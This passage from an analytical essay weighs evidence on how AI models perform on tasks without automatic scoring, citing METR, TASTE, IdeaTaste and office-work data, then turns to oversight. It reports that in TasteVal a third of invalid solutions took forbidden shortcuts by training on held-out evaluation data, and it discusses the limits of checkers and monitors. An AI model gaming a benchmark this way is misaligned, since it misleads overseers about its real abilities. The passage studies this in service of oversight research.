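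Both models lost at least half of their advantage, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts had worked with the scores. In response, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used suitable public data for these tests, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, so its tests predicted the real score poorly. A better model can apparently make up for part of what is lost without a checker.

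The November 2026 update from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes tasks with no automatic score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

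Yet METR's rating of the models' evaluation designs rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. The length of checkable tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). No comparable rate exists for the judgement tasks, because METR has too few of them.

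Another test is Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, in which a model reads 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety and predicts which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. The margin of error with 92 pairs is about ten percentage points, so the model did clearly worse than the researchers, and its lead over guessing may be due to chance.

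*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to propose research from the literature available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of human researchers in both the papers they cited and the ideas they stated. But this benchmark rewards predicting what people will do next. An excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly, so the benchmark can't detect a model whose taste is better than the field's.

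Ordinary office work gives a less controlled comparison. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks their models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google. The lack of a checker is one possible reason for the gap, but real tasks may also depend on unwritten knowledge about the company or on other people's replies.

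Together, these studies support a modest version of the defence. Models are weaker on tasks that are hard to score, and a high score on checkable problems doesn't reliably predict how much weaker. But models have also improved on some of these hard-to-score tasks, so the evidence doesn't point to a fixed ceiling at human level. The evidence is too limited to show whether the gap between the two kinds of task is closing.

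Silver and Sutton suggest narrowing it by replacing human judgements made in advance with measured consequences. A system that designs cakes could learn from whether people enjoyed eating them, instead of from an expert's opinion of the recipe. A tutoring system could use exam results, and a system for reducing global warming could use carbon dioxide measurements. These signals don't require an expert to foresee which strategy will work, but they are far slower and noisier than Lean's check of a proof. Students take exams only occasionally, and many things besides the tutor affect their grades.

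### Consequences for safety

The attack on HAWK, which expert reviewers had missed, shows that in at least one kind of work, a model that learned from people can find dangerous things that no person had found. A security team can no longer assume that a weakness is out of a model's reach because the published literature doesn't mention it.

The loss is limited, because a model that can outperform people at finding proofs or attacks does not necessarily have harmful goals or the ability to carry out a complicated plan in the world. Cohen and Hutter's safety argument also still holds for systems that only imitate, though most of the systems in these cases did more than imitate.

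Checkers let an overseer accept work without trusting or even understanding whoever produced it, as mathematicians did with the Riemann proof. People could use a powerful model's work in the same way on any question they can state precisely enough.

Such a check establishes only that the stated claim holds. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can verify, from an intelligible one, which shows people why a claim is true. The two used to come together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. An overseer who has only a logical proof may not know what else follows from its methods, or whether they would work as an attack on something else.

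A check also covers only what its designers thought to include. In TasteVal, a program scored every solution, but Jaffe and Sherburn needed a separate AI auditor to look for forbidden shortcuts, and they confirmed each one it flagged by hand. A third of the invalid solutions had trained on data reserved for measuring progress. The auditor found no such violations in the final solutions of the newest models. The team attributes this partly to careful prompts and task design.

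Many questions that matter to an overseer have no program to score them, such as whether a research plan is wise or whether a model's advice leaves out something important. These questions are closer to METR's judgement tasks than to a theorem in Lean. People still have to assess the work themselves or rely on another model whose judgement they cannot fully check.
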